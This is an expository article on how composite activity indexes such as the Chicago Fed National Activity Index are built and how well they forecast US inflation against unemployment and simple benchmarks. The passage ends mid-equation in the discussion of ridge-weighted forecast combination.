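# Composite economic indicators as predictors of inflation: how they are built and how well they forecast

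## How an indicator is used to forecast inflation and how the forecast is tested

A composite economic indicator combines many published series, such as output, jobs, sales, orders and housing, into one number. Some economists use that number in an equation that forecasts inflation, in place of the usual single proxy, such as the unemployment rate. A composite can forecast inflation better than unemployment does but worse than a rule based only on past inflation, so it needs to be tested against both.

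### Inflation, activity and slack

Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tracks it with several price indexes, each covering a different group of goods and services. Most US forecasting work uses the consumer price index (CPI), the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index or the GDP price index. The PCE index reflects changes in what people buy more quickly than the CPI does, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is inflation?*. "Core" versions usually leave out food and energy, whose prices often change sharply. A model that forecasts one index well may forecast another poorly.

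Slack is how far the economy is below its normal use of labour and capacity. The European Central Bank's explainer *What is economic slack?* (2018) gives idle factory machines and people who cannot find work as examples, and explains why slack should affect prices. While many people are looking for jobs, firms can hire without raising wages, so their wage costs stay flat and they have little need to raise prices. As the spare workers and machines run out, firms raise wages to find and keep staff, and prices follow. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026) traces the idea to A. W. Phillips, who found in 1958, using data from 1861 to 1957, that British wages had grown faster when unemployment was low. Economists later applied the relation to prices, and a forecast of inflation from past inflation plus a measure of activity or slack is still called a Phillips curve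 forecast.

Activity, unlike slack, is how fast the economy is producing, hiring and selling. Both can be high in the first year after a deep recession, when output may grow at 5% while unemployment is still at 9%. A forecaster who uses growth rates will then expect more inflation than one who uses gaps. There is somewhat more support in theory for using gaps, but they are harder to measure. The output gap compares actual output with potential output, the amount the economy could sustain, which can't be observed and has to be estimated. These estimates are often least certain for the recent past and the present, the periods a forecaster needs them for. The *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2024) from the RBA, Australia's central bank, acknowledges that the output gap is not necessarily the most useful leading indicator of inflation, and gives measures of spare capacity in the labour market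 a larger role.

Many standard methods of computing gaps estimate a series' trend at each date using data from before and after it, so the gap for 1980 partly reflects what happened in 1981. This is fine for studying history, but a forecaster in 1980 would not have had the 1981 data. Forecasting studies therefore use one-sided gaps, which rely only on data up to the date in question.

### The forecasting equation

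The standard tool is a single regression. Stock and Watson (1999), in *Forecasting Inflation*, wrote it first with the unemployment rate and then with any indicator $x$ in its place:

$$\pi^{h}_{t+h}-\pi_t=\mu+\sum_{i=0}^{p}\beta_i\,x_{t-i}+\sum_{j=0}^{q}\gamma_j\,\Delta\pi_{t-j}+e_{t+h}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation in the latest month and $\pi^{h}_{t+h}$ is average inflation over the next $h$ months, both at an annual rate. The left side is what the forecaster wants to predict, which is how much higher or lower inflation will be over the next $h$ months than it is now. The $\beta$ terms contain the indicator's current value and some past values. The $\gamma$ terms contain recent changes in inflation, where $\Delta\pi_t$ is this month's inflation minus last month's. The error $e_{t+h}$ is the part of the change in inflation that the equation doesn't explain.

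Using a fixed $\mu$ amounts to assuming that the NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, never changes. Suppose the $\beta$ coefficients on unemployment add up to −0.5 and $\mu$ is 2.5. With unemployment steady at 5%, the unemployment terms cancel $\mu$ and the equation predicts no change in inflation, so the NAIRU is 5%. With unemployment steady at 7%, the equation predicts that inflation will fall by one percentage point.

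Putting the change in inflation on the left side of the equation also assumes that inflation has no fixed level to which it returns. If the indicator and the past changes carried no information, the forecast would be current inflation plus a constant.

This is a direct forecast, because the regression predicts inflation $h$ periods ahead from today's data in a single step. An iterated forecast instead predicts one period ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next period, and repeats this until it reaches the horizon. This requires forecasting the indicator as well as inflation, which is one reason direct forecasts are common in this literature. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026), for example, uses a direct regression to forecast CPI inflation one, two and four quarters ahead.

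### Why a hundred series do not fit

A forecaster can add more indicators to the right-hand side of the equation, but least squares has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than observations. Stock and Watson had 189 candidate series and allowed lags of up to eleven months. An equation with the current value and eleven lags of every series would need 2,268 coefficients for the indicators alone. Their data set covered 465 months, from January 1959 to September 1997, and their first test forecast, made in January 1970, could use at most 120 of them.

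Longer data histories have not solved the problem of having too many series for the number of observations. Many researchers now use two public databases from the St. Louis Fed for this work, the monthly FRED-MD and the quarterly FRED-QD. FRED-QD holds 245 US series, most of which begin in 1959 and so covered 264 quarters by the end of 2024. FRED-MD had 126 series and 807 months in spring 2026, according to the documentation of the software package macroforecast. A monthly model with twelve coefficients per series would have 1,512 coefficients to estimate from those 807 months.

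Having slightly more observations than coefficients is not much better. In the textbook case of independent, normally distributed data, a regression with 245 predictors and 264 observations has an expected squared forecast error about fifteen times the variance of the noise, even if every predictor belongs in the equation. With one predictor, the expected squared error is less than 1% above that variance. The large regression fits past data closely but forecasts badly, because it has enough coefficients to fit the noise as well.

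A forecaster can reduce the number of coefficients by first combining the series into a composite, $C_t=w_1x_{1t}+\dots+w_nx_{nt}$, and entering $C_t$ in the equation as a single indicator. In a small example from Bargman and colleagues, a regression with three predictors and eight quarterly lags of each has 25 coefficients, counting the constant. If the three predictors share one set of weights and one pattern of lags, it has 12. The weights can be estimated from how the series move together, which uses none of the inflation data. Fitting them to inflation instead brings back part of the original problem, because the inflation data must then be used to estimate the weights too.

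A forecaster can also keep a few series and drop the rest. Stock and Watson considered trying every model with up to three indicators and choosing the best by a statistical criterion. They decided against it because the chosen model would probably be badly overfitted. With 189 candidate indicators, there are about 1.1 million such models, and some will fit well by luck.

The remaining option is to run a separate small equation for each series and average the forecasts. Errors that the forecasts do not share then partly cancel. If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, their average has a mean squared error 10% lower than that of either one. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would be 50% lower. Forecasts based on different macroeconomic series tend to miss the same turning points, so in practice the gain is usually closer to 10% than to 50%.

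### Testing on the past

A good fit to past data is poor evidence that an equation can forecast. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a survey of the literature since 1993, Stock and Watson cite work by Stephen Cecchetti finding that fit within the sample was essentially unrelated to later forecasting performance. Researchers therefore usually run a pseudo out-of-sample test, in which they make a forecast at each past date using only data for the period up to that date.

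In their 1999 exercise, Stock and Watson forecast inflation from January 1980 to January 1981 by choosing the lag lengths and estimating the coefficients from data through January 1980 only. The latest twelve-month inflation rate available to them ran from January 1979 to January 1980, so the newest observation in the regression paired that rate with the indicator's January 1979 value. They then put the indicator's January 1980 value into the estimated equation to produce the forecast. After recording the error, they moved on to February 1980, re-estimated everything and forecast again. Forecasting every month from January 1970 to September 1996 produced 321 forecasts for each indicator.

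The test is called "pseudo" because the researcher often uses figures that statistical agencies have since revised, which a forecaster in 1980 would not have had. Hindsight also enters when someone tests 189 indicators this way and reports the best, because they chose it using the same decades of data on which they tested it. Stock and Watson warned that some of their best individual indicators might do worse after the sample ended.

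At each forecast date, the researcher has to decide how much past data to use. Recursive estimation keeps the first observation fixed, so the sample grows with every step. Rolling estimation uses a window of constant length, ten years in the Stock and Watson survey, and drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. Recursive estimation gives more precise coefficients if the relation between the indicator and inflation is stable. If the relation has shifted, the influence of older data fades faster under rolling estimation, but the coefficients are noisier. Bargman and colleagues compromise by keeping all the data but halving the weight on an observation for every ten years of age.

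The score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors over the test period. Its square root, the RMSE, is in percentage points of inflation. To compare two models, researchers divide one model's MSE or RMSE by the other's. A relative MSE below 1 means the model in the numerator forecast more accurately.

Some papers report relative MSE and others relative RMSE, and the two are easily confused. A relative RMSE of 0.80 is a relative MSE of 0.64 (0.80 × 0.80), so an RMSE 20% lower means an MSE 36% lower. In a footnote, Bargman and colleagues convert an RMSE improvement of less than 20% into an MSE improvement of less than 10%, but the correct limit is 36%. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) describes one set of forecasts as having an RMSE 45% below the benchmark in one period and 52% above it in the next. The paper's table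 gives 0.55 and 1.52 as ratios of MSE, so the RMSE was about 26% lower and then 23% higher.

These ratios are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of outcomes, so their errors are nearly the same. According to the Stock and Watson survey, the years 1990–2003 contain only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter forecasts. In the 2007 paper, the standard errors on relative MSEs at that horizon run from 0.05 to 0.20, so a ratio of 0.90 from a single test may well be luck.

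### The forecasts to beat

A univariate benchmark uses only past inflation. The autoregression is the most natural one because it is the forecasting equation above without the $x$ terms. Any difference in accuracy between the two forecasts then comes from the indicator, including the error added by estimating its coefficients. But the autoregression can forecast poorly, so beating it may be only weak evidence that the indicator is useful.

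In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian tested three sets of Phillips curve forecasts against the simple rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last year. None of the three sets was more accurate than the rule. With quarterly data, this rule is the four-quarter random walk. Its forecast is the average of the last four quarterly inflation rates, so it has no parameters to estimate.

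The MA(1) for changes in inflation, where MA stands for moving average, has one main coefficient, $\theta$:

$$\Delta\pi_t=a_t-\theta a_{t-1}$$

The $a_t$ are unpredictable shocks. If $\theta$ is positive, part of each shock reverses in the next period. The resulting forecast is a weighted average of past inflation, with weights $(1-\theta)$, $(1-\theta)\theta$, $(1-\theta)\theta^2$ and so on. Stock and Watson (2007) estimated $\theta$ for quarterly inflation in the GDP price index at about 0.28 for 1960–1983 and 0.66 for 1984–2004. A value near 0.25 puts three quarters of the weight on the latest quarter. At 0.65, the last four quarters get weights of 0.35, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10, which are not far from the equal weights of the four-quarter random walk. This largely explains why such a crude rule did well after 1984.

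The same model is easier to interpret if inflation is written as a slow trend plus temporary noise, $\pi_t=\tau_t+\eta_t$, where the trend moves by a random step each quarter, $\tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. The change in inflation is then $\varepsilon_t+\eta_t-\eta_{t-1}$. Successive changes share a noise term with opposite signs, and changes further apart share no terms, which is the pattern an MA(1) produces. A larger $\theta$ means that noise is larger relative to movements in the trend, so the forecaster should average over more quarters instead of giving most of the weight to recent data.

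That balance has shifted over the decades, so Stock and Watson let it vary in their unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility (UC-SV). The model keeps the trend and the noise, but the logarithm of each one's variance follows its own random walk. The forecast at every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. The model is in effect an MA(1) whose $\theta$ adjusts as inflation becomes less or more volatile. On their estimates, the trend typically moved by nearly 1.5 percentage points a quarter in the 1970s and early 1980s and by less than 0.2 after 1990.

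These simple rules are still the benchmark for other forecasts. Using US core PCE data up to early 2025, Bargman and colleagues found that the MA(1) was the best of their initial set of methods at forecasting one quarter ahead. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) reports that a univariate forecast was excellent until 2020, and that a model built on microdata beat it only after that.

The table uses four years of invented figures, in per cent, to show how the choice of benchmark forecast can reverse the conclusion about whether an indicator forecasts inflation well. Inflation was 2.5% in the year before the table begins.

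| Year | Actual inflation | Forecast using unemployment | Forecast using a composite | Four-quarter random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| MSE | | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The unemployment forecast misses by one point every year and the composite by 0.8, so the composite's MSE relative to the unemployment forecast is 0.64, a large gain by the standards of this literature. But the random walk misses by 0.7, which makes the composite's MSE relative to the random walk 0.64/0.49, or 1.31. A forecaster would have done better by repeating last year's inflation. Suppose an autoregression had an MSE of 0.81 over the same four years. The composite's MSE relative to the autoregression would be 0.79, so it would look successful in a paper that used the autoregression as its only benchmark,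 having beaten both the autoregression and the unemployment forecast.

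## Turning many series into one activity index

An average of many series can track the economy more closely than any one of them, because the errors in the individual series partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on which series go into the average.

### Why averaging removes noise

Suppose each series is the sum of a common factor, an unobserved movement that all the series share, and some noise of its own:

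$$x_{it}=f_t+e_{it}$$

The factor $f_t$ might be the overall pace of the economy. The noise $e_{it}$ is whatever affects series $i$ alone, such as a sampling error in an employment survey or a mild winter that brings house-building forward. A forecaster wants to measure the factor but observes only the noisy series. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the factor. If the factor and the noise each have a variance of 1, a single series has a variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.50.

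Averaging $n$ such series leaves the factor unchanged, since every series contains the same $f_t$. If the noise terms are uncorrelated with one another, their average has a variance of only $1/n$. The reliability of the mean is then

$$\frac{1}{1+1/n}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 0.91 for ten series. The gain carries over to the forecasting equation. If the factor explains 20% of the variation in future changes in inflation, and the noise has nothing to do with inflation, a single series explains 10% and the mean of ten explains 18%.

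Now let every pair of noise terms have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average contains $n$ variances of 1 and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho$, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e_t)=\frac{n+n(n-1)\rho}{n^2}=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With ten series and $\rho=0.5$, the noise variance is 0.55, so the reliability is 1/1.55, or 0.65. Adding more series barely helps, because the noise variance stays above 0.5. Three series already give a reliability of 0.60, and a thousand would give just under 0.67.

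Correlated noise is common in economic data because many series describe the same sector. A strike at car plants lowers manufacturing output, durable goods output, factory hours and shipments in the same month, and averaging those four series does not remove the strike's effect.

The argument also assumes that the noise is useless for forecasting inflation. If house-building affects prices through its own channel, averaging it with eighty other series discards that information. But an index has the advantage that the forecaster no longer has to pick a single proxy for activity. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), Stock and Watson ask whether the unemployment rate, capacity utilisation or the GDP gap is the best measure of activity for predicting inflation, and propose pooling all the candidates instead.

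### Choosing series and removing their trends

An index builder first decides which series to include. Stock and Watson used judgement to choose 215 monthly series representing fourteen categories, including output, jobs, interest rates, exchange rates, stock prices and price indexes. An index of activity would leave out the financial and price series. Availability also limits the choice. Only 149 of the 215 series covered the whole period from 1959 to 1998. Stock and Watson filled the gaps in the others with values implied by the estimated factors, re-estimated the factors, and repeated the two steps.

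Most of these series grow over time, and the builder has to remove the trend before combining them. If the trend remains, unrelated series can appear to share a factor. A series that drifts makes only a few long swings in forty years, so two such series often seem to move together, or in opposite directions, by chance. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few weighted sums can account for nearly all the variation in a large set of drifting series that have no common factor.

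Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 independent series, half of them random walks and half pure noise. With 100 observations, the three leading components seemed to explain 38% of the total variance, even though the series were unrelated. A longer sample did not help, since the figure was still 37% with 1,000 observations.

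The simplest remedy is to use growth rates. For output or employment, the builder takes the change in the logarithm from one month to the next, which is approximately the percentage change. For a series already in per cent, such as the unemployment rate, the builder can take the simple change or leave it alone, and researchers disagree about which is right. (Hamilton and colleagues propose avoiding such case-by-case decisions by using the error of a two-year-ahead forecast for every series.)

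The choice between growth rates and gaps largely determines whether the composite measures activity or slack. Suppose output falls by 1% in one quarter and by 0.3% in the next. Growth has improved, but output is further below its trend. An index of growth rates therefore tends to reach its lowest point in the middle of a recession, as Hamilton and colleagues found for two such indexes. A gap keeps widening until output grows faster than trend again.

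Forecasting with gaps requires a one-sided trend, which uses no data from later periods. This rules out the usual form of the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the best-known method. A three-year centred average shows how later data can change a gap. Suppose output is 100 in years 1 and 2. If it rises to 103 in year 3, the average for year 2 is 101 and the gap between output and that average is −1. If output falls to 97 instead, the average is 99 and the gap is +1.

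If output and inflation tend to rise together, a forecasting equation fitted to that gap will appear to forecast better from year 2 than it could have at the time. A one-sided average of years 1 and 2 gives a trend of 100 and a gap of zero in both cases.

Future data can also get in through the later steps if the researcher computes means, outlier limits or weights from the whole sample. To avoid this in their 2002 tests, Stock and Watson repeated the screening, standardising and factor estimation at every forecast date, using only observations up to that date, though they still used revised figures.

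### Outliers and units

Strikes, storms and coding errors produce extreme values that can distort an index for every month in the sample. If a series has 100 observations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a single observation of 20 raises the standard deviation to 2.2. Dividing the series by this larger standard deviation shrinks ordinary movements to less than half their previous size.

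The usual cutoff for outliers is a multiple of the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Stock and Watson replaced observations more than ten interquartile ranges from the median with missing values. This works for isolated errors but less well for a real collapse. Hamilton and colleagues report that a cutoff of ten interquartile ranges marks 40 of 126 series in the FRED-MD database as outliers in April 2020 alone. An index that drops all of these observations leaves out much of the deepest part of the pandemic recession.

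Next, the builder standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose housing starts typically move by 8% a month and employment by 0.2%. Movements in a plain average of the two would come almost entirely from housing starts. After standardising, typical movements in the two series are the same size. The builder also gives negative weights to series such as unemployment, which fall when the economy strengthens.

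### Equal weights and principal component weights

With equal weights, the composite is the average of the standardised series. The weights don't have to be estimated, but a series that has little to do with the others counts as much as the rest.

The most common alternative is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the standardised series that captures the largest share of their joint variance. Write $R$ for the matrix of correlations between the series and $w$ for the column of weights. The composite then has variance $w'Rw$. Doubling every weight would quadruple this variance without changing anything of interest, so the weights must satisfy $w'w=1$. Maximising the variance under that condition gives

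$$Rw=\lambda w$$

A column of weights that solves this equation is an eigenvector of $R$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $w'$ gives $w'Rw=\lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the composite. The first principal component uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The $n$ standardised series have a total variance of $n$, so this component explains a share $\lambda/n$ of the total.

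Take three series, A, B and C, where every pair has a correlation of 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalue is 2, so the component explains 2/3 of the variance. Because the weights are equal, the principal component here is the same index as the simple average, apart from scale.

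Next, add an exact copy of A. Let $a$ be the weight on each copy of A and $b$ the weight on each of B and C. The eigenvector equation reduces to two lines:

$$2a+b=\lambda a,\qquad a+1.5b=\lambda b$$

Eliminating $a$ and $b$ gives $\lambda^2-3.5\lambda+2=0$, whose larger root is 2.78, so $b=0.78a$. The two copies of A together now have $2a/(2a+2b)$ of the weight, or 56%, up from a third. The explained share of variance also rises, from 67% to 70%, although the copy adds no new information.

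Adding the copy makes the index worse. In the earlier model, the series have a correlation of 0.5 when the factor and the noise have equal variances, and the average of A, B and C then has a reliability of 0.75. With the copy included, the reliability of the principal component falls to 0.71. An equally weighted average of the four series would give A half the total weight and have a reliability of 0.73. Principal component weights lower the reliability more than equal weights do because the method treats the perfect correlation between the copies as evidence of a strong common factor.

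Principal-component weights do better than equal weights when some series are irrelevant. If the fourth series is unrelated to A, B and C instead of a copy of A, the first principal component gives it a weight of zero and reliability stays at 0.75. Equal weighting gives it a quarter of the total weight, which lowers reliability to 0.64.

*Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, by Stock and Watson, proves that principal components recover the true factors as the numbers of series and observations grow, provided the noise is not too strongly correlated across series. Adding ten more breakdowns of factory output to an index increases the number of series but does not bring it closer to meeting that condition. The choice of series therefore largely determines the weights, even when a formula computes them.

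### The Chicago Fed National Activity Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Chicago Fed National Activity Index (CFNAI), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes monthly. It follows the activity index in Stock and Watson's 1999 study and is the first principal component of 85 monthly measures of real activity. The published history starts in March 1967.

The Chicago Fed transforms the series in four ways. The table gives examples, with their current weights from the Chicago Fed's list of indicators. The Chicago Fed scales these weights so that the absolute values of all the weights in the list add up to 1.

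| Transformation | Series | Examples, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly change in the logarithm | 60 | Manufacturing output (0.021), private payrolls (0.020), consumer spending (0.013) |
| Monthly change | 8 | Unemployment rate (−0.015), weekly hours in manufacturing (0.011) |
| Logarithm of the level | 7 | Housing starts (0.009), building permits (0.009) |
| None | 10 | ISM manufacturing survey index (0.013), inventory-to-sales ratio in manufacturing and trade (−0.015) |

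Of the 85 series, 68 enter as changes of one kind or the other, so the CFNAI mainly measures activity. The unemployment rate has 1.5% of the total weight and enters only as a monthly change. The index contains some information about slack, such as the ratio of job openings to unemployed people, which enters as a level with a weight of 0.015. But a forecaster who replaces the unemployment rate with the CFNAI switches both from slack to activity and from one series to many, so either change could explain a better forecast.

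*Background on the Chicago Fed National Activity Index* (Chicago Fed, 2026) divides the series into four categories. The last column of the table below shows how much each category added to the index for November 2025.

| Category | Series | Share of weight | Contribution, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and income | 23 | 31.9% | +0.08 |
| Employment, unemployment and hours | 24 | 32.8% | −0.07 |
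| Personal consumption and housing | 15 | 13.5% | −0.02 |
| Sales, orders and inventories | 23 | 21.8% | −0.03 |
| Total | 85 | 100% | −0.04 |

The problem with copies is larger here. Sixteen of the 85 series are industrial production indexes, and they overlap heavily. Total industrial production, manufacturing, durable manufacturing and nondurable manufacturing are each a separate series. Equal weights would give the sixteen 19% of the total, while the principal component gives them 25%. The five consumer spending series have about 5%, or 8% if retail sales are included, although consumer spending is about two thirds of US GDP.

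*A New "Big Data" Index of U.S. Economic Activity* (2019), published in the Chicago Fed's own journal, acknowledges the common criticism that the existing index gives manufacturing too much importance. It attributes this to the longer histories of manufacturing series, which make them easier to include. The article proposes a 500-series alternative and ties it to GDP growth, partly to avoid mistaking movements within one sector for movements in the whole economy.

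The weights may still suit inflation forecasting. Factory output swings more over the business cycle than spending on services does, and an index that gives it a large weight may pick up turning points well. But the weights are calculated without regard to inflation or the size of each sector, so only a forecasting test can show whether they work for predicting inflation.

In most months the series broadly move together, so the exact weights matter mainly when the series diverge. In November 2025, for example, 40 of the 85 series contributed positively and 45 negatively.

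The Chicago Fed re-estimates the weights every month and finds that this causes only small revisions. For the estimation, it trims extreme values at six times the interquartile range. Since May 2020, it has applied the resulting weights to the untrimmed data, so extreme months appear in the index at full size without distorting the weights.

Finally, the Chicago Fed rescales the index to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to its *About the CFNAI*, zero corresponds to an economy growing at its historical average rate. Zero doesn't mean that the economy has no slack. A reading of −1 is one standard deviation below average, not one percentage point below. Because the average covers the period since 1967, a lasting slowdown in growth would make readings in ordinary months slightly negative.

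The monthly index is volatile, so the Chicago Fed also publishes its three-month average, the CFNAI-MA3. On 26 January 2026, the Chicago Fed (2026) reported index values of −0.24 for September, −0.42 for October and −0.04 for November 2025, which average −0.23.

Averaging over time reduces noise especially well in growth rates. If the level of a series contains an independent error $u_t$ each month, its monthly growth contains $u_t-u_{t-1}$. Over three months the errors in between cancel, so the average growth rate contains only $(u_t-u_{t-3})/3$, which has one ninth of the variance. However, the average describes the economy as it was about a month earlier.

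The Chicago Fed associates a three-month average of the index above +0.70 with a growing likelihood of a sustained rise in inflation, but only when an expansion is more than two years old. Earlier in a recovery, growth is usually fast while many workers and machines are still idle, and the index has often been high without such a rise.

### How many factors to keep

Principal components can produce more than one index from the same data. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One informal way to choose the number is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stop where they level off. A more formal method is a criterion by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Serena Ng, which chooses the number of factors $r$ that minimises

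$$\log\left(1-\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r}{N}\right)+r\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\log(\min\{N,T\})$$

where $N$ is the number of series and $T$ the number of observations. The term on the left falls as more factors explain more of the variance, and the term on the right is a penalty that rises with each factor. For 85 series and 705 months, the penalty is 0.059 per factor, so another factor has to reduce the unexplained variance by about 6% to be worth keeping. If the first left 70% unexplained, the second would have to account for at least 4% of the total.

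This criterion often keeps several factors. In Stock and Watson's 215 series, the first six factors explained 13.7%, 8.5%, 4.8%, 4.0%, 3.4% and 4.1% of the variance. With 480 months of data, the penalty would be about 0.036, and all six would pass. The criterion can also be badly wrong when the data still contain trends. In the simulation by Hamilton and colleagues, the correct number of factors was zero, but the criterion chose three or more in every sample of 400 observations.

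Even when the criterion finds the correct number of factors, that number may not be the best for forecasting inflation, because the criterion measures how well the factors describe the 215 series. The factor that best explains housing starts may be useless for predicting inflation, and including it adds coefficients to estimate. Stock and Watson forecast US inflation from 1970 to 1998 by adding different numbers of factors to an autoregression. For CPI inflation twelve months ahead, the MSE relative to the autoregression alone was 0.64 with one factor, 0.67 with two, 0.76 with three and 0.74 with four. The standard errors are around 0.14, so these differences are weak evidence on their own, but one factor was also best or close to best for the other price indexes they tried.

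A single factor is also easier to interpret. The first factor in their data mainly reflected output and employment, while the second mixed interest rate spreads with unemployment and capacity utilisation. When an index includes only activity series, as the Chicago Fed's does, the case for reading the first component as the overall pace of the economy is even stronger.

Some forecasts need more than one factor. When Stock and Watson forecast industrial production twelve months ahead, adding one factor to the autoregression gave a relative MSE of 1.06, slightly worse than using no factors. Adding two factors reduced it to 0.63.

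## The US activity index against unemployment and simple benchmarks

Stock and Watson reported in 1999 that an index built from 61 measures of US activity forecast inflation more accurately than the unemployment rate did between 1970 and 1996. Their result led to the Chicago Fed National Activity Index (CFNAI). In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian tested forecasts based on unemployment and on the CFNAI over 1984–1999, and neither did better than assuming inflation would stay at the previous year's rate. The two results are compatible because the studies used different benchmarks and their test periods only partly overlap.

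### The index against unemployment

In the 1999 working paper, Stock and Watson chose the 61 activity series from 189 candidates. The figures given here come from that paper and may differ from those in the published article, which used 168 variables, according to Hamilton and colleagues.

The 61 series cover output, jobs, sales, consumption, housing, inventories and orders. Series with a trend enter as growth rates, so the index measures activity more than slack. At each forecast date, Stock and Watson re-estimated the first principal component of the series and used it in the forecasting equation in place of unemployment. They forecast CPI and PCE deflator inflation twelve months ahead and reported results for 1970–83 and 1984–96 separately.

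The table gives each forecast's MSE relative to the unemployment forecast's MSE. The last row gives the unemployment forecast's RMSE in percentage points.

| Forecast | CPI, 1970–83 | CPI, 1984–96 | PCE, 1970–83 | PCE, 1984–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity index (one factor) | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| One to six activity factors | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| One factor from all candidate series | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
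| Activity forecasts, ridge-weighted | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Activity forecasts, simple average | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Capacity utilisation | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales, gap | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales, growth | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Autoregression | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| No change in inflation | 1.90 | 2.44 | 1.30 | 2.78 |
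| RMSE of the unemployment forecast | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The activity index did better than unemployment in all four columns, but by very different margins. For the CPI, it reduced the RMSE from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points in the first period and only from 1.4 to 1.3 in the second.

The standard errors are also large. The index's ratio for the CPI in 1970–83 is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.09, so it is more than three standard errors below 1. Its other three ratios are each only a little over one standard error below 1.

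Stock and Watson also ran a regression that combines the two forecasts:

$$\pi_{t+12}=\lambda f^{\,\text{index}}_t+(1-\lambda)f^{\,\text{unemp}}_t+\varepsilon_{t+12}$$

Here $\pi_{t+12}$ is actual inflation over the next twelve months and each $f$ is a forecast of it. The index forecast adds nothing to the unemployment forecast if $\lambda$ is 0, and the unemployment forecast adds nothing to the index forecast if $\lambda$ is 1. The estimates were 1.82 and 0.75 for the CPI and 1.21 and 0.86 for the PCE deflator, all at least 2.6 standard errors above 0. This is good evidence that the index contains information about inflation that unemployment lacks. To show that the index forecast is more accurate, $\lambda$ would have to be above 0.5, and only the estimate of 1.82 is clearly above that.

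Part of the index's advantage may come from timing. Stock and Watson found that it led the unemployment rate by several months and swung more over the business cycle. In the late 1990s, just after their sample ended, inflation was repeatedly lower than conventional Phillips curves forecast. They cite work showing that equations with other activity measures did much better in this period than those with unemployment.

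### Single series that beat the index

Capacity utilisation and the manufacturing and trade sales gap both forecast the CPI slightly better than the activity index in 1984–96, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.87 against 0.88. Total sales by wholesalers did slightly better than the activity index for both price indexes, with ratios of 0.82 and 0.86 in Stock and Watson's tables. This conflicts with their statement that no single-indicator model beat their one-factor models for both indexes in the second period.

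A forecaster in 1984 would have had little reason to choose any of these series. In 1970–83, capacity utilisation had a ratio of 0.99 for the CPI and wholesalers' sales had 0.98, so neither was noticeably better than unemployment. The strongest single series in that period was the purchasing managers' index, a survey of manufacturers, with ratios of 0.74 for the CPI and 0.73 for the PCE deflator. These rose to 0.96 and 0.99 in the later period. The activity index did not have to be the best in either period to be useful, because it forecast inflation much better than unemployment did in both. Stock and Watson also argue that luck is less of a problem for the composites than for the individual series, because they tried far fewer composites.

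The results for single series also show that whether activity or slack forecasts better depends on the period. Stock and Watson tested each trending series both as a growth rate and as a one-sided gap. When industrial production was used to forecast the CPI, the growth rate did better than the gap in the first period (1.00 against 1.11) but worse in the second (1.09 against 0.91). Most of the other series reversed in the same way. Since the activity index consists mainly of growth rates, this reversal may be one reason its lead over unemployment shrank after 1983.

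### Other ways of using the same series

Using more factors did not reliably improve the forecasts. A forecast using one to six activity factors, with the number set at each date by a statistical criterion, beat the one-factor index only for the PCE deflator in 1984–96. For the CPI in the same years, it was no better than the forecast based on unemployment.

Averaging the forecasts from separate equations, one per series, worked less well than averaging the series themselves. The simple average of the activity forecasts had a ratio of 0.97 for the CPI in 1970–83, compared with 0.69 for the index. Stock and Watson also estimated weights for the forecasts with a form of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to ordinary least squares. Their version chooses the weights $w_i$ to minimise

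$$\sum_t\Big(\pi_{t+12}-\sum_i w_i f_{it}\Big)^2+c\sum_i\Big(w_i-\tfrac1n\Big)^2$$

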